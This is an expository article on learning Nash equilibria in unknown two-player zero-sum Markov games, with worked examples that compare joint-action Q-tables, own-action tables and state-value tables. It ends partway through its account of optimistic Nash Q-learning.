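# Learning Nash equilibria in unknown two-player zero-sum Markov games without a joint-action Q-table

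## What does it mean to learn an equilibrium of an unknown Markov game?

A two-player zero-sum Markov game moves from state to state over several steps. At every step, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The two actions together determine a reward and the probability of each possible next state, and whatever one player gains the other loses. Lloyd Shapley defined the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Game theorists still call such games stochastic, but "Markov game" is the usual term in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act well from rewards.

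The standard solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. Players who know the rules can compute an equilibrium, but players who don't must learn by playing what their actions lead to. Methods for this fall into two families. Nash Q-learning and its relatives estimate how good every pair of actions is in every state, while V-learning keeps a single number per state and uses a separate rule to choose actions. The families differ in how many games they need and in whether a player has to see the other's moves.

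### The game and its values

Most of the learning literature studies what Farina's lecture *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (2024) calls the finite-horizon or "episodic" form, in which play stops after a fixed number of steps, $H$. Shapley's original games had no fixed length. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry, every step had some chance of ending the game whatever the players did, and both players had optimal policies that did not depend on the step number. With a fixed horizon, the step number matters because a player on the last step has no future rewards to consider.

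An episode is one complete play of the game, and the learner plays $K$ episodes. The max-player has $A$ actions and tries to maximize the total reward, while the min-player has $B$ actions and tries to minimize it. Each step has at most $S$ states. If the players choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the max-player receives a reward $r_h(s,a,b)$ between 0 and 1, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)$. An episode has $H$ steps, so its total reward lies between 0 and $H$.

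The max-player's policy, $\mu$, assigns a probability to each of the player's actions at every step and state. The min-player has a policy $\nu$ of the same form, and the two players draw their actions independently. These are called Markov policies because they depend only on the step and the current state. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, also allow general policies, which may depend on the episode's history and a random number. Markov policies are enough to play an equilibrium, but general policies matter because an opponent may use them and some learning algorithms output them.

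Once $\mu$ and $\nu$ are fixed, two kinds of value describe what the max-player can expect. The state value $V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ at step $h$ to the end of the episode. The joint-action value $Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$ is the same total on the condition that the players first take actions $a$ and $b$ and follow their policies afterwards. The Bellman equations link the two:

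$$Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\mu,\nu}(s')$$

$$V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)=\sum_{a,b}\mu_h(a\mid s)\,\nu_h(b\mid s)\,Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$$

No reward remains after the last step, so $V_{H+1}^{\mu,\nu}$ is zero everywhere. If we know $r$ and $P$, we can work backwards from there to evaluate any pair of policies exactly.

### Solving one matrix at a time

We can see where an equilibrium comes from in a game with two steps and two actions per player, which we call the X/Y game. If the players choose the same action at the start state, play moves to state X, and otherwise to state Y. The first step gives no reward. At X, the max-player receives 1 if the actions match and 0 if they differ. The rewards at Y are the same, except that a match on action 2 gives 1/2.

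Take X on its own. If the max-player had to announce its action in advance, the min-player would choose the other one and pay nothing. If the min-player had to announce, the max-player would match it and collect 1. So the order of announcement makes all the difference, as long as the players announce actions. It makes none if they announce probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that for any finite reward matrix $M$, with $x$ and $y$ ranging over the probability vectors of the two players,

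$$\max_x\min_y\;x^\top M y\;=\;\min_y\max_x\;x^\top M y .$$

On the left, the max-player commits to $x$ and the min-player replies knowing $x$; on the right, the roles are reversed. Both sides equal the value of the matrix game, and a pair $x,y$ that attains it is a Nash equilibrium. At X, both players choose each action half the time and the value is 1/2.

Y takes slightly more work. Suppose the max-player plays action 1 with probability $p$. The min-player loses $p$ on average by replying with action 1 and $(1-p)/2$ by replying with action 2. It will choose the reply with the smaller loss, so the max-player should make that smaller loss as large as possible. This happens when the two are equal, at $p=1/3$, and the value is 1/3. The max-player tries for the larger payoff of 1 only a third of the time because, if it tried more often, the min-player would reply with action 2. By the same reasoning,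 the min-player also plays action 1 with probability 1/3.

All this depends on the players' interests being opposed. For general payoffs, computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *V-Learning*), which in practice means nobody knows a fast method that always works.

Von Neumann's theorem does not apply directly to the whole X/Y game, because it needs a payoff that is linear in each player's probabilities. Bai and colleagues point out that $V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ in general is not. In the X/Y game, the expected total contains the product of the max-player's probabilities at the start and at X. One solution is to list complete plans. A plan fixes an action at the start and one for each of the four ways in which play can arrive at the second step, so each player makes five choices and has 32 plans. The theorem does apply to the 32-by-32 matrix of payoffs for each pair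 of plans. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, uses this observation to show that every game with finitely many stages has a value. The method is impractical for computing the value, because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations a plan has to cover.

Shapley's recursion needs far less. At the last step there is no future, so the reward matrix of each state is the whole game that remains. Solve it and write down its value. Then go back one step, add to each reward the expected value of the state that follows, solve the resulting matrices, and continue to the first step. With stars for equilibrium values,

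$$Q_h^*(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^*(s')$$

$$V_h^*(s)=\max_x\min_y\sum_{a,b}x(a)\,y(b)\,Q_h^*(s,a,b)$$

These are the Bellman equations again, except that the value of a matrix game has replaced the average under fixed policies. In *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sorin treats this step as a single operation on any guess $f$ about the worth of states. The operation adds $f$ of the new state to the payoff from playing once, then takes the value of the resulting game. In the X/Y game, the recursion first solves X and Y, which makes a match at the start worth 1/2 and a mismatch 1/3. Both players again choose each action with equal probability, so the value of the game is halfway between, 5/12.

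| State | $Q^*$, both play 1 | $Q^*$, max 1, min 2 | $Q^*$, max 2, min 1 | $Q^*$, both play 2 | $V^*$ | Equilibrium probability of action 1 (either player) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

It is not obvious that solving the steps separately gives an equilibrium of the whole game. Renault's proof is short, and the example shows how it runs. Let the max-player choose evenly at the start. Whatever the min-player does there, play reaches X and Y with equal probability. From X the max-player can guarantee 1/2 and from Y it can guarantee 1/3, so it secures at least 5/12 overall. The min-player, by the same recipe, holds the total to at most 5/12. Since each side can enforce the number alone, no cleverer plan can move it, including one that remembers how play got to X. (Renault averages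 rewards over stages where the learning literature adds them up, so in Renault's units the game is worth 5/24.)

### What the learner does not know

Anyone who knows $r$ and $P$ can run this recursion without playing the game. In an unknown Markov game, the learner starts without them. In the X/Y game, for instance, it would not know that matching actions lead to X, and it could learn the rewards at Y only by going there. Outcomes in that game are deterministic, so a designer controlling both players could observe all the rules in eight episodes, one for each pair of actions at X and at Y. Random outcomes make the general problem slower to learn, because one visit gives little information about a probability. Exploration also slows learning, because neither player alone decides whether play reaches X or Y, and some states may come up rarely.

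The literature also uses "unknown" to mean that the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the word this way, and notes that it describes what the player observes and that the paper assumes no knowledge of the transitions in any case. More recent papers avoid the ambiguity. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls a setting informed if the learner sees the opponent's actions and uninformed if it does not. With those terms, "unknown" can keep its plain meaning, that the learner has not been told the rules.

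An uninformed learner sees its own action, the reward and the next state. If it plays action 1 and lands in X, it cannot tell whether the opponent's action or chance led there. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026), by Liu, Luo and colleagues, studies this setting with a learner that minimises losses, so the signs are flipped. The learner knows the horizon, the number of episodes, the states and its own actions, but not even which actions the opponent has. The opponent may know the game and the learner's algorithm, adapt to the learner's past actions, and choose its policy for each episode after seeing the learner's, but it cannot foresee future random draws. The paper mentions practical examples such as radio transmitters that share a network without knowing each other's simultaneous decisions, and security work under limited surveillance.

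How much harder hidden actions make learning depends on who controls the opponent. Tian and colleagues distinguish two settings, which need different performance measures. In self-play, the designer runs the learning algorithm for both players, typically in a simulator, and wants a good pair of policies at the end, so rewards earned during training do not count. In online play, the designer controls only one player, the opponent may do anything, and rewards count from the first episode.

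### Scoring self-play: distance from equilibrium

A pair of policies can have a value near $V^*$ without being near an equilibrium, so a proper test has to let each side respond to the other's policy. Suppose the max-player always chooses action 1 at X while the min-player chooses each action with equal probability. The expected payoff is 1/2, exactly the equilibrium value, yet the min-player could reduce it to 0 by always choosing action 2.

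Write $V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)$ for the most that any max-player can earn against $\nu$ from the initial state, and $V_1^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1)$ for the least to which any min-player can hold $\mu$. When a Markov policy is fixed, computing the best reply to it is an ordinary one-player problem: run the recursion backwards and at each state pick the best single action. The distance of the pair $(\mu,\nu)$ from equilibrium is the gap between $V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)$ and $V_1^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1)$. Bai and colleagues call the pair an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium when this gap is no larger than $\epsilon$.

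The Nash value always lies between the two values, so the gap is the amount by which the min-player's policy gives away too much plus the amount by which the max-player's policy secures too little.

Suppose both players in the X/Y game choose evenly between their actions everywhere, which is wrong only at Y. A max-player who best-responds to this plays action 1 at Y, where the expected payoff is then 1/2, as it is at X, and earns 1/2 in total. A best-responding min-player plays action 2 at Y, which lowers the expected payoff there to 1/4 and the total to 3/8. The gap between the two totals is 1/8, of which 1/12 comes from the min-player's mistake and 1/24 from the max-player's. Jin and colleagues instead use the larger of the two players' possible gains from deviating. The even policies give a total of 7/16 against each other, so either player could gain 1/16. The two definitions never differ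 by more than a factor of two.

Sample complexity is the number of episodes that suffices to find an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium, usually allowing a small probability of failure. It is a natural measure for this problem because episodes can be hard to collect. Bai and colleagues recall that the largest AlphaGo Zero model, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, trained on tens of millions of games over more than a month. They observe that this is tolerable in a simulator but not for robots or cars.

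Sample complexity is usually stated in $\tilde O$ notation, which gives a rate of growth and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For their version of Nash Q-learning, Bai and colleagues prove that a constant times $H^5SAB\,\iota/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough, where $\iota=\log(SABT/p)$, $T$ is the total number of steps and $p$ is the permitted probability of failure. In $\tilde O$ notation this becomes $\tilde O(H^5SAB/\epsilon^2)$. The omitted factor $\iota$ can be large. With ten states, ten actions per player, ten steps per episode, a million episodes and a 1 per cent chance of failure, it is about 28. But it grows slowly, since ten times as many episodes add only 2.3 to it, whereas halving $\epsilon$ quadruples $H^5SAB/\epsilon^2$. The notation is therefore useful for comparing how methods scale, but it is a poor guide to how many episodes a given game will take.

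### Scoring online play: Nash-value regret

A learner who controls one side cannot promise an equilibrium, because the other side may never play one. What it can hope for is the reward that an equilibrium policy would have secured. Tian and colleagues measure the shortfall by what later papers call Nash-value regret:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V_1^*(s_1^k)-V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1^k)\Big)$$

Here $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$ are the two players' policies in episode $k$, and $s_1^k$ is the initial state, which an adversary may choose. A learner that played $\mu^*$ from the beginning would have a regret of zero or less against any opponent. A learner that has to discover the game first will lose something, but if its regret grows more slowly than $K$, its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. A regret of $\sqrt K$, for example, is 100 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode.

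Suppose a max-player in the X/Y game always chooses evenly among its actions. Against a min-player who best-responds, it earns 3/8 per episode, below the Nash value of 5/12, so its regret grows by 1/24 per episode and reaches 100 after 2,400 episodes. Against a min-player who also chooses evenly, it earns 7/16 per episode, which is above the Nash value, so its regret falls below zero even though its policy has not improved. Small regret therefore guarantees reward but does not show that the policy is good. The reward guarantee is strong because it holds whatever the opponent does. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies the same regret for unknown games that consist of a single matrix, for the same reason.

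The Nash value is an easy target when the opponent is weak. In the X/Y game, a learner could earn a full point per episode against a min-player who always chose action 1, but a learner that earned only 5/12 would still have no Nash-value regret. External regret is more demanding because it compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose the Nash value as the more modest goal.

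### Three tables a learner could keep

Whichever score is used, the learner must store what it learns, and there are three natural tables for this. The smallest holds one value for each step and state. In the X/Y game that is 3 numbers, for the start, X and Y. An own-action table holds a value for each of the learner's own actions at each step and state, averaged over the opponent's current play, which makes 6 numbers for the max-player. These values can change when the opponent's play changes. At Y they are 1/2 and 1/4 if the min-player chooses evenly, and 1/3 each if it plays the equilibrium. The joint-action Q-table has an entry for every pair of actions at each step and state, 12 in all. If both players follow the equilibrium after that pair, the entries are the values of $Q^*$ in the table above.

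In general, the three tables have up to $HS$, $HSA$ and $HSAB$ entries. With $H=S=A=B=2$, the joint-action table would have 16 entries, but the X/Y game has only one state at its first step, so 4 of those entries correspond to a state that does not exist. Papers also define $S$ differently. Tian and colleagues use it for the largest number of states at any one step, while Liu and colleagues, in the $\sqrt K$ paper, use it for the total number of states across all steps, which absorbs the factor $H$.

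The three tables hardly differ in size when each player has two actions. In a game with 10 steps, 50 states and 20 actions per player, the table of state values has 500 entries, the table of own-action values has 10,000, and the table of joint-action values has 200,000. The gap widens with more players. Jin and colleagues give the example of ten players with ten actions each, where a joint-action table would need ten billion entries for every state at every step, while a table of state values would still need one.

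## Why does a Q-table need the opponent's actions?

The joint-action table is by far the largest of the three, and the reason for keeping it comes from single-player problems. If the min-player has only one action in every state, a Markov game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in an environment with fixed rules. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) analysed a method that Watkins had proposed three years earlier for acting well in such a process without knowing its rules.

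The learner keeps an estimate $Q_h(s,a)$ for every step, state and action. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_h(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a')\Big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target in the large brackets. Watkins and Dayan let the process run without a fixed end and multiply the future term by a discount factor $\gamma<1$, which gives later rewards less weight. A single target is noisy because $s'$ is random. But each next state occurs with the probability given by the transition rule, so the targets average out to the right value over many visits, and the learner never has to store transition probabilities. With $\alpha=1/n$ at the $n$-th update, the entry is the average of all its targets so far.

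Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets an entry recover from any starting guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of noise shrink to zero. The choice $\alpha=1/n$ meets both learning-rate conditions.

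Once the estimates are right, the learner can get its policy from $Q$ by choosing the action with the largest entry in each state. A smaller table of state values would show which states are good but not which actions lead to them.

### One entry for every pair of actions

In 1994, Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, carried the method over to two-player zero-sum games under the name minimax-Q. The table has an entry for each pair of actions, and the value of a matrix game replaces the maximum. For a game with a fixed horizon, the learner makes two changes after each move:

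$$Q_h(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_h(s,a,b)+\alpha\,\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

$$V_h(s)\leftarrow\max_x\min_b\sum_a x(a)\,Q_h(s,a,b)$$

The probabilities $x$ that solve the second line become the learner's policy at $s$. The minimum runs over single actions because, once $x$ is fixed, the min-player can do no better by mixing actions than by playing its best single one. Finding $x$ means solving a linear program for the largest number $v$ such that some $x$ earns at least $v$ against every $b$. Littman worried about the computation needed to solve one after every move, and suggested that approximate solutions might be enough.

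We can illustrate the method with state Y of the X/Y game. Littman initializes every Q-table entry to 1. Rewards at Y are deterministic, so we can use a learning rate of 1, which means each visit overwrites one entry.

| Latest visit to Y | $Q$, both play 1 | $Q$, max 1, min 2 | $Q$, max 2, min 1 | $Q$, both play 2 | $V$ | Max-player's probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
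| Max 1, min 2, reward 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Max 2, min 1, reward 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both play 2, reward 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Three visits are enough to recover the value of 1/3 and the equilibrium mixture. The entries for the start state take longer because their targets are the current estimates of $V$ at X and Y, so the learner has to update these entries again after those estimates have settled.

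Littman's paper contained no convergence proof. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls being unable to find one, and later working out conditions with Csaba Szepesvári that minimax-Q satisfied. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) state in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that the table converges to the equilibrium values with probability 1 if every pair of actions keeps recurring in every state and the learning rates behave as in the one-player case. The learner cannot meet the first condition alone. If the min-player never chooses action 2 at Y, two of the four entries there stay at 1 forever.

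Still, the table has a fixed target, because the opponent's play affects how often the learner updates an entry but not the value the entry should converge to. At Y, the entry for max 1 and min 2 should be 0 whether the min-player chooses action 2 often or rarely.

### Which entry should change?

Now suppose the max-player cannot see the opponent's action. It plays action 1 at Y and receives a reward of 0. It should update the Q-table entry for action 1 and the opponent's action $b$, but it does not know $b$.

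Perhaps the rewards give it away. After enough visits the learner will notice that action 1 pays either 1 or 0 and that action 2 pays either 0 or 1/2, so it might guess that the opponent has two actions. It would still have to work out which payoff of action 1 goes with which payoff of action 2. Both of these matrices fit, with the learner's actions as rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1/2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

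If the opponent chooses each of its two actions half the time, both matrices give action 1 a reward of 1 half the time and action 2 a reward of 1/2 half the time. The left matrix is the real Y, with a value of 1/3. The right one has a value of 0, because the min-player can always choose its second action, which gives a reward of 0. A learner that filled in its table by guessing could end up with either matrix.

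### Two games that no amount of data can tell apart

The same thing happens with transitions, where it also affects earlier steps. Here are the transition rule for the start state of the X/Y game and an alternative in which the min-player alone determines the next state.

| Max-player's action | Min-player's action | Next state in the X/Y game | Next state in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | X | X |
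| 1 | 2 | Y | Y |
| 2 | 1 | Y | X |
| 2 | 2 | X | Y |

Suppose the min-player chooses its first action uniformly at random. Then in both games, each of the learner's actions leads to X half the time and to Y half the time. X and Y are the same in both games, and if the min-player's policy is Markov, its play there doesn't depend on its first action. Any record of an episode that the learner could see therefore has the same probability in both games, so the learner cannot tell them apart, no matter how many episodes it plays or which statistical test it uses.

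Yet the X/Y game is worth 5/12 and the alternative only 1/3, because in the alternative the min-player would always choose action 2, sending play to Y. The max-player's choice at the start makes no difference in the alternative, so always choosing action 1 is harmless there. But in the X/Y game, a min-player who noticed this habit would choose action 2 every time and hold the total to 1/3. If the learner could see the min-player's actions, it could tell which game it was in from four episodes, one for each pair of actions.

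The same problem arises against any fixed policy $\nu$, not only an even mixture. The learner's data give one next-state distribution for each of its own actions, the average $\sum_b\nu_h(b\mid s)\,P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)$. A different game, in which the opponent's action has no effect and these averages are the actual transition probabilities, would produce the same data. The learner could find out more if the opponent changed policy. For example, a min-player who began to favour action 1 at the start would soon expose the difference between the two games above. But the opponent can keep choosing evenly for as long as it likes and switch when that is to its advantage.

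Tian and colleagues point out that a learner who cannot see the opponent's actions cannot learn the transition function even with infinitely many episodes. A natural strategy for online play is "explore-then-commit", in which the learner spends some episodes estimating the rules and then follows the equilibrium of the estimated game. Without seeing the opponent's actions, such a learner cannot achieve regret that grows more slowly than $K$. In their February 2026 paper on uninformed games, Liu and colleagues likewise explain that a learner can neither build a transition model nor maintain a joint-action table because the opponent's actions are hidden.

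### A table over the learner's own actions

The obvious repair is to drop $b$ from the table and keep own-action values instead:

$$q_h(s,a)=\sum_b\nu_h(b\mid s)\,Q_h(s,a,b)$$

A learner can estimate these averages without seeing $b$, because each reward and next state it observes is already a sample from them. It can run ordinary Q-learning as if the opponent were part of the environment. If the opponent never changes policy, this treatment is accurate and the convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan applies. Once the estimates have converged, choosing the action with the largest entry in each state is a best response to that opponent.

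Most opponents change how they play. If the min-player always plays action 1 at Y, the max-player's own-action values there are $(1,0)$. If it always plays action 2, they are $(0,1/2)$. These values change when the opponent's play changes, and an average over past visits lags behind. Suppose the min-player plays action 1 on the first 1,000 visits to Y. The learner takes the action with the larger estimate, except on one visit in ten, when it picks at random. After these visits its estimates are $(1,0)$, and it has tried action 2 about 50 times. The min-player then switches permanently to action 2. With plain averages, the two estimates do not cross until about 2,000 visits later. Until then the learner earns about 0.025 per visit, while the equilibrium mixture would have guaranteed 1/3. A constant learning rate shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier.

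Faster tracking would not solve the other problem. At equilibrium, the max-player's own-action values at Y are $(1/3,1/3)$. Because these are equal, a learner that knows them exactly and takes the largest entry can settle on either action. If it always plays one action, the min-player can reply with the other and hold it to 0. Splitting ties evenly is better but still guarantees only 1/4. The equilibrium mixture is $(1/3,2/3)$, which the learner cannot work out from the values $(1/3,1/3)$ alone.

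This is true of mixed equilibria in general. A player who randomizes at equilibrium must get the same value from every action it uses, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones. The proportions therefore depend not on the player's own values but on how the payoff varies with the opponent's action. The mixture at Y came from the equation $p=(1-p)/2$, whose left side comes from the column for $b=1$ and right side from the column for $b=2$. Averaging over $b$ merges the columns, which removes the equation. The joint table keeps them separate, so it gives the mixture directly.

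Littman's experiments show how much this can hurt a player in a larger game. Two players compete for a ball on a grid of four rows and five columns. Each chooses one of five moves at the same time, and a player with the ball scores by stepping into the opposite goal. A defender can block any predictable attacker indefinitely. Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning, whose table left out the opponent's action. In each pair, one policy learned against a random opponent and the other against a copy of itself. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new Q-learner to beat it.

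| Training | Won against a random player | Won against a hand-built player | Won against its own trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, against a random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, against itself | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, against a random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, against itself | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The Q-learner trained against itself did best against the hand-built player, which Littman attributed to luck, because it had happened on a perfect defence against that particular opponent. Neither Q-learner scored a goal against its challenger. An equilibrium policy would have won half its games against its challenger, so the minimax-Q policies had not converged either. The experiment changed both the table and the way of choosing actions, so it cannot separate their effects. But Littman mainly blamed the way Q-learning chooses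 actions, because it looks for a deterministic policy and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

### Randomizing from own-action values

If taking the largest entry is the trouble, the learner can choose less sharply. A smoothed best response gives each action a probability that grows with its value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls the smoothing. At a high temperature the learner chooses almost evenly among its actions, and at a temperature close to zero it almost always takes the best one. Two policies that are smoothed best responses to each other form a Nash distribution, which approaches a Nash equilibrium as $\tau$ falls.

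At Y, with $\tau=0.1$, the Nash distribution has the max-player choosing action 1 with probability 0.39 and the min-player with probability 0.30. The max-player's own-action values are then 0.303 and 0.348, so they are no longer tied, and the small gap between them determines the mixture. With $\tau=0.01$, the max-player's probability is 0.338, close to the correct 1/3, and the values are 0.329 and 0.336. The lower temperature is more accurate but also more sensitive to errors in the values. If the learner overestimates the value of action 1 by 0.02, its probability of playing that action rises from 39 to 44 per cent at $\tau=0.1$, but from 34 to 79 per cent at $\tau=0.01$.

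Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, built a learning rule on this idea for discounted games, which have no fixed horizon. Each player sees the state, its own action and its own reward. It needs no knowledge of the rules, and it need not know that the game is zero-sum or even that there is an opponent. It keeps an own-action table $q$ and a state-value table $v$, plays the smoothed best response to $q$, and updates both:

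$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\min\Big\{1,\frac{\alpha}{\pi(a\mid s)}\Big\}\big(r+\gamma\,v(s')-q(s,a)\big)$$

$$v(s)\leftarrow v(s)+\beta\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)-v(s)\Big)$$

Dividing by $\pi(a\mid s)$ corrects for the fact that a player updates only the estimate for the action it took, which would otherwise leave the estimates for rarely chosen actions out of date. The division makes each update ten times as large for an action chosen a tenth of the time, so on average all the estimates are updated at the same speed. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that without this correction, convergence is not guaranteed even when the players repeat a single zero-sum matrix game. They credit the correction to David Leslie and Edmund Collins, who proved in 2005 that it leads such players to a Nash distribution, provided that the estimates stay bounded.

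In games with several states, an own-action value can change because the opponent has changed its policy at this state or because the values of later states have changed. Sayin and colleagues therefore make $\beta$ shrink faster than $\alpha$. The state values then change so slowly that the players are in effect repeating one matrix game at each state, and $q$ has time to adjust to the opponent's current play. Each player also keeps its own value table, and the two tables need not be negatives of each other, so the games they act on are not exactly zero-sum while they learn. Much of the proof shows that this mismatch disappears.

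The weaker version of the theorem assumes that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other with positive probability, and that the temperature falls to a small positive level and stays there. Both players' value estimates then end up, with probability 1, within a fixed distance of the equilibrium values. The stronger version assumes that every state is reachable from every other whatever the players do, and that the temperature falls slowly to zero. The estimates then converge to the equilibrium values. In both versions, the policies that approach an equilibrium are weighted averages of those the players have used, and the theorem does not cover the policies they are using at any given moment.

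The accuracy of the weaker version depends heavily on the discount factor. Sayin and colleagues simulated a game with five states, three actions per player, rewards between $-1$ and 1 and $\gamma=0.6$, and let the temperature fall to 0.0002. Their bound on the error in the values is about 0.007 for this game. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the same temperature, the bound would be almost 9, where values range from $-100$ to 100.

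These guarantees require both players to follow the rule. If only one does, its averaged policy approaches a best response to the opponent's policy, provided the opponent's policy converges. A more serious limitation is that all these results are asymptotic. They describe where the estimates end up if play continues forever, but don't bound the number of moves needed to get within a given distance.

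Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, bounded the number of samples that a related method needs. Each player learns smoothed responses in an inner loop while its state values stay frozen, then updates those values in an outer loop. Smoothing alone explores too little. In a matrix game with two actions each, payoffs between $-1$ and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the analysis can guarantee only that a player tries each action about once in 485 million plays. After adding deliberate exploration, Chen and colleagues proved that on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ samples are enough to find an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this bound by 256, compared with 4 for the Nash Q-learning of Bai and colleagues, which records both players' actions. The settings differ, and $\epsilon^{-8}$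 may well overstate what the method needs, but so far this method of learning without seeing the opponent's actions has a far weaker guarantee.

### State values alone

A learner that stores only state values $V$ avoids the problem with action values and has a fixed target, since the Nash value at Y is 1/3 however the opponent behaves. But state values do not determine a policy. Suppose the two diagonal payoffs at Y are swapped, so that a match on action 1 pays 1/2 and a match on action 2 pays 1. The value at Y is still 1/3, and $V^*$ is unchanged at every state, but the max-player's equilibrium probability of choosing action 1 rises from 1/3 to 2/3. A learner that kept the old probability would secure only 1/6 at Y, half the value. A learner that knew the rules could compute $Q^*$ from $V^*$ and solve the matrix at each state to find the right mixture. One that does not know the rules cannot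 do this, so if it stores only state values, it must learn its mixtures by a separate procedure that works from its own actions and rewards.

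## What does it cost to learn the joint-action table when the opponent's actions are visible?

A learner that sees both actions knows which entry of the joint-action table to update after every move. Littman's minimax-Q worked this way, but it converges only if every pair of actions keeps recurring, and its update rule doesn't ensure this. In 2020, Bai and colleagues addressed this problem for self-play with optimistic Nash Q-learning, which steers play towards pairs with few visits. This let them bound the number of episodes the method needs. Its name comes from an earlier method by Junling Hu and Michael Wellman for games with general payoffs.

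### An upper and a lower estimate

A cell is a combination of a step, a state and a pair of actions. For each cell, the method keeps a count of visits, an upper estimate $\overline Q_h(s,a,b)$ that starts at $H$, the largest total reward possible in an episode, and a lower estimate $\underline Q_h(s,a,b)$ that starts at 0. For each step and state, it also keeps an upper and a lower state value, $\overline V_h(s)$ and $\underline V_h(s)$, and a joint policy $\pi_h(\cdot,\cdot\mid s)$, which gives a probability to every pair of actions and is uniform at the start.

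At each step, the algorithm draws a pair $(a,b)$ from the joint policy, plays it and observes the reward $r$ and next state $s'$. If this is the $t$-th visit to the cell, the updates are

$$\overline Q_h(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\overline Q_h(s,a,b)+\alpha_t\big(r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big)$$

$$\underline Q_h(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\underline Q_h(s,a,b)+\alpha_t\big(r+\underline V_{h+1}(s')-\beta_t\big)$$

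The algorithm then computes a new joint policy for state $s$ from the two matrices $\overline Q_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ and $\underline Q_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)$. The average of each matrix under this policy becomes the new $\overline V_h(s)$ or $\underline V_h(s)$. Apart from the choice of policy, this is ordinary Q-learning done twice, with a bonus $\beta_t$ that pushes the two estimates apart. The learning rate and the bonus are

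$$\alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},\qquad \beta_t=c\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}},$$

where $c$ is a large constant and $\iota$ is the same logarithmic factor as before.

The learning rate equals 1 on the first visit, so the initial estimate is discarded. It then falls more slowly than $1/t$, so recent targets count for more. In a game with ten steps, after 1,000 visits to a cell, the latest 100 targets carry about 68 per cent of the weight, compared with 10 per cent in a plain average. Early targets should count for less because they were computed from next-state values that were still far off.

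The rate also limits how much errors compound. An error in one target affects every later value of the entry, and with this rate the effects sum to $1+1/H$ times the original error. Errors pass back through at most $H$ steps, so they grow by a factor of at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than 2.72. With $\alpha_t=1/t$, this sum would grow with the logarithm of the number of visits, and compounding it over $H$ steps would give a bound exponential in $H$.

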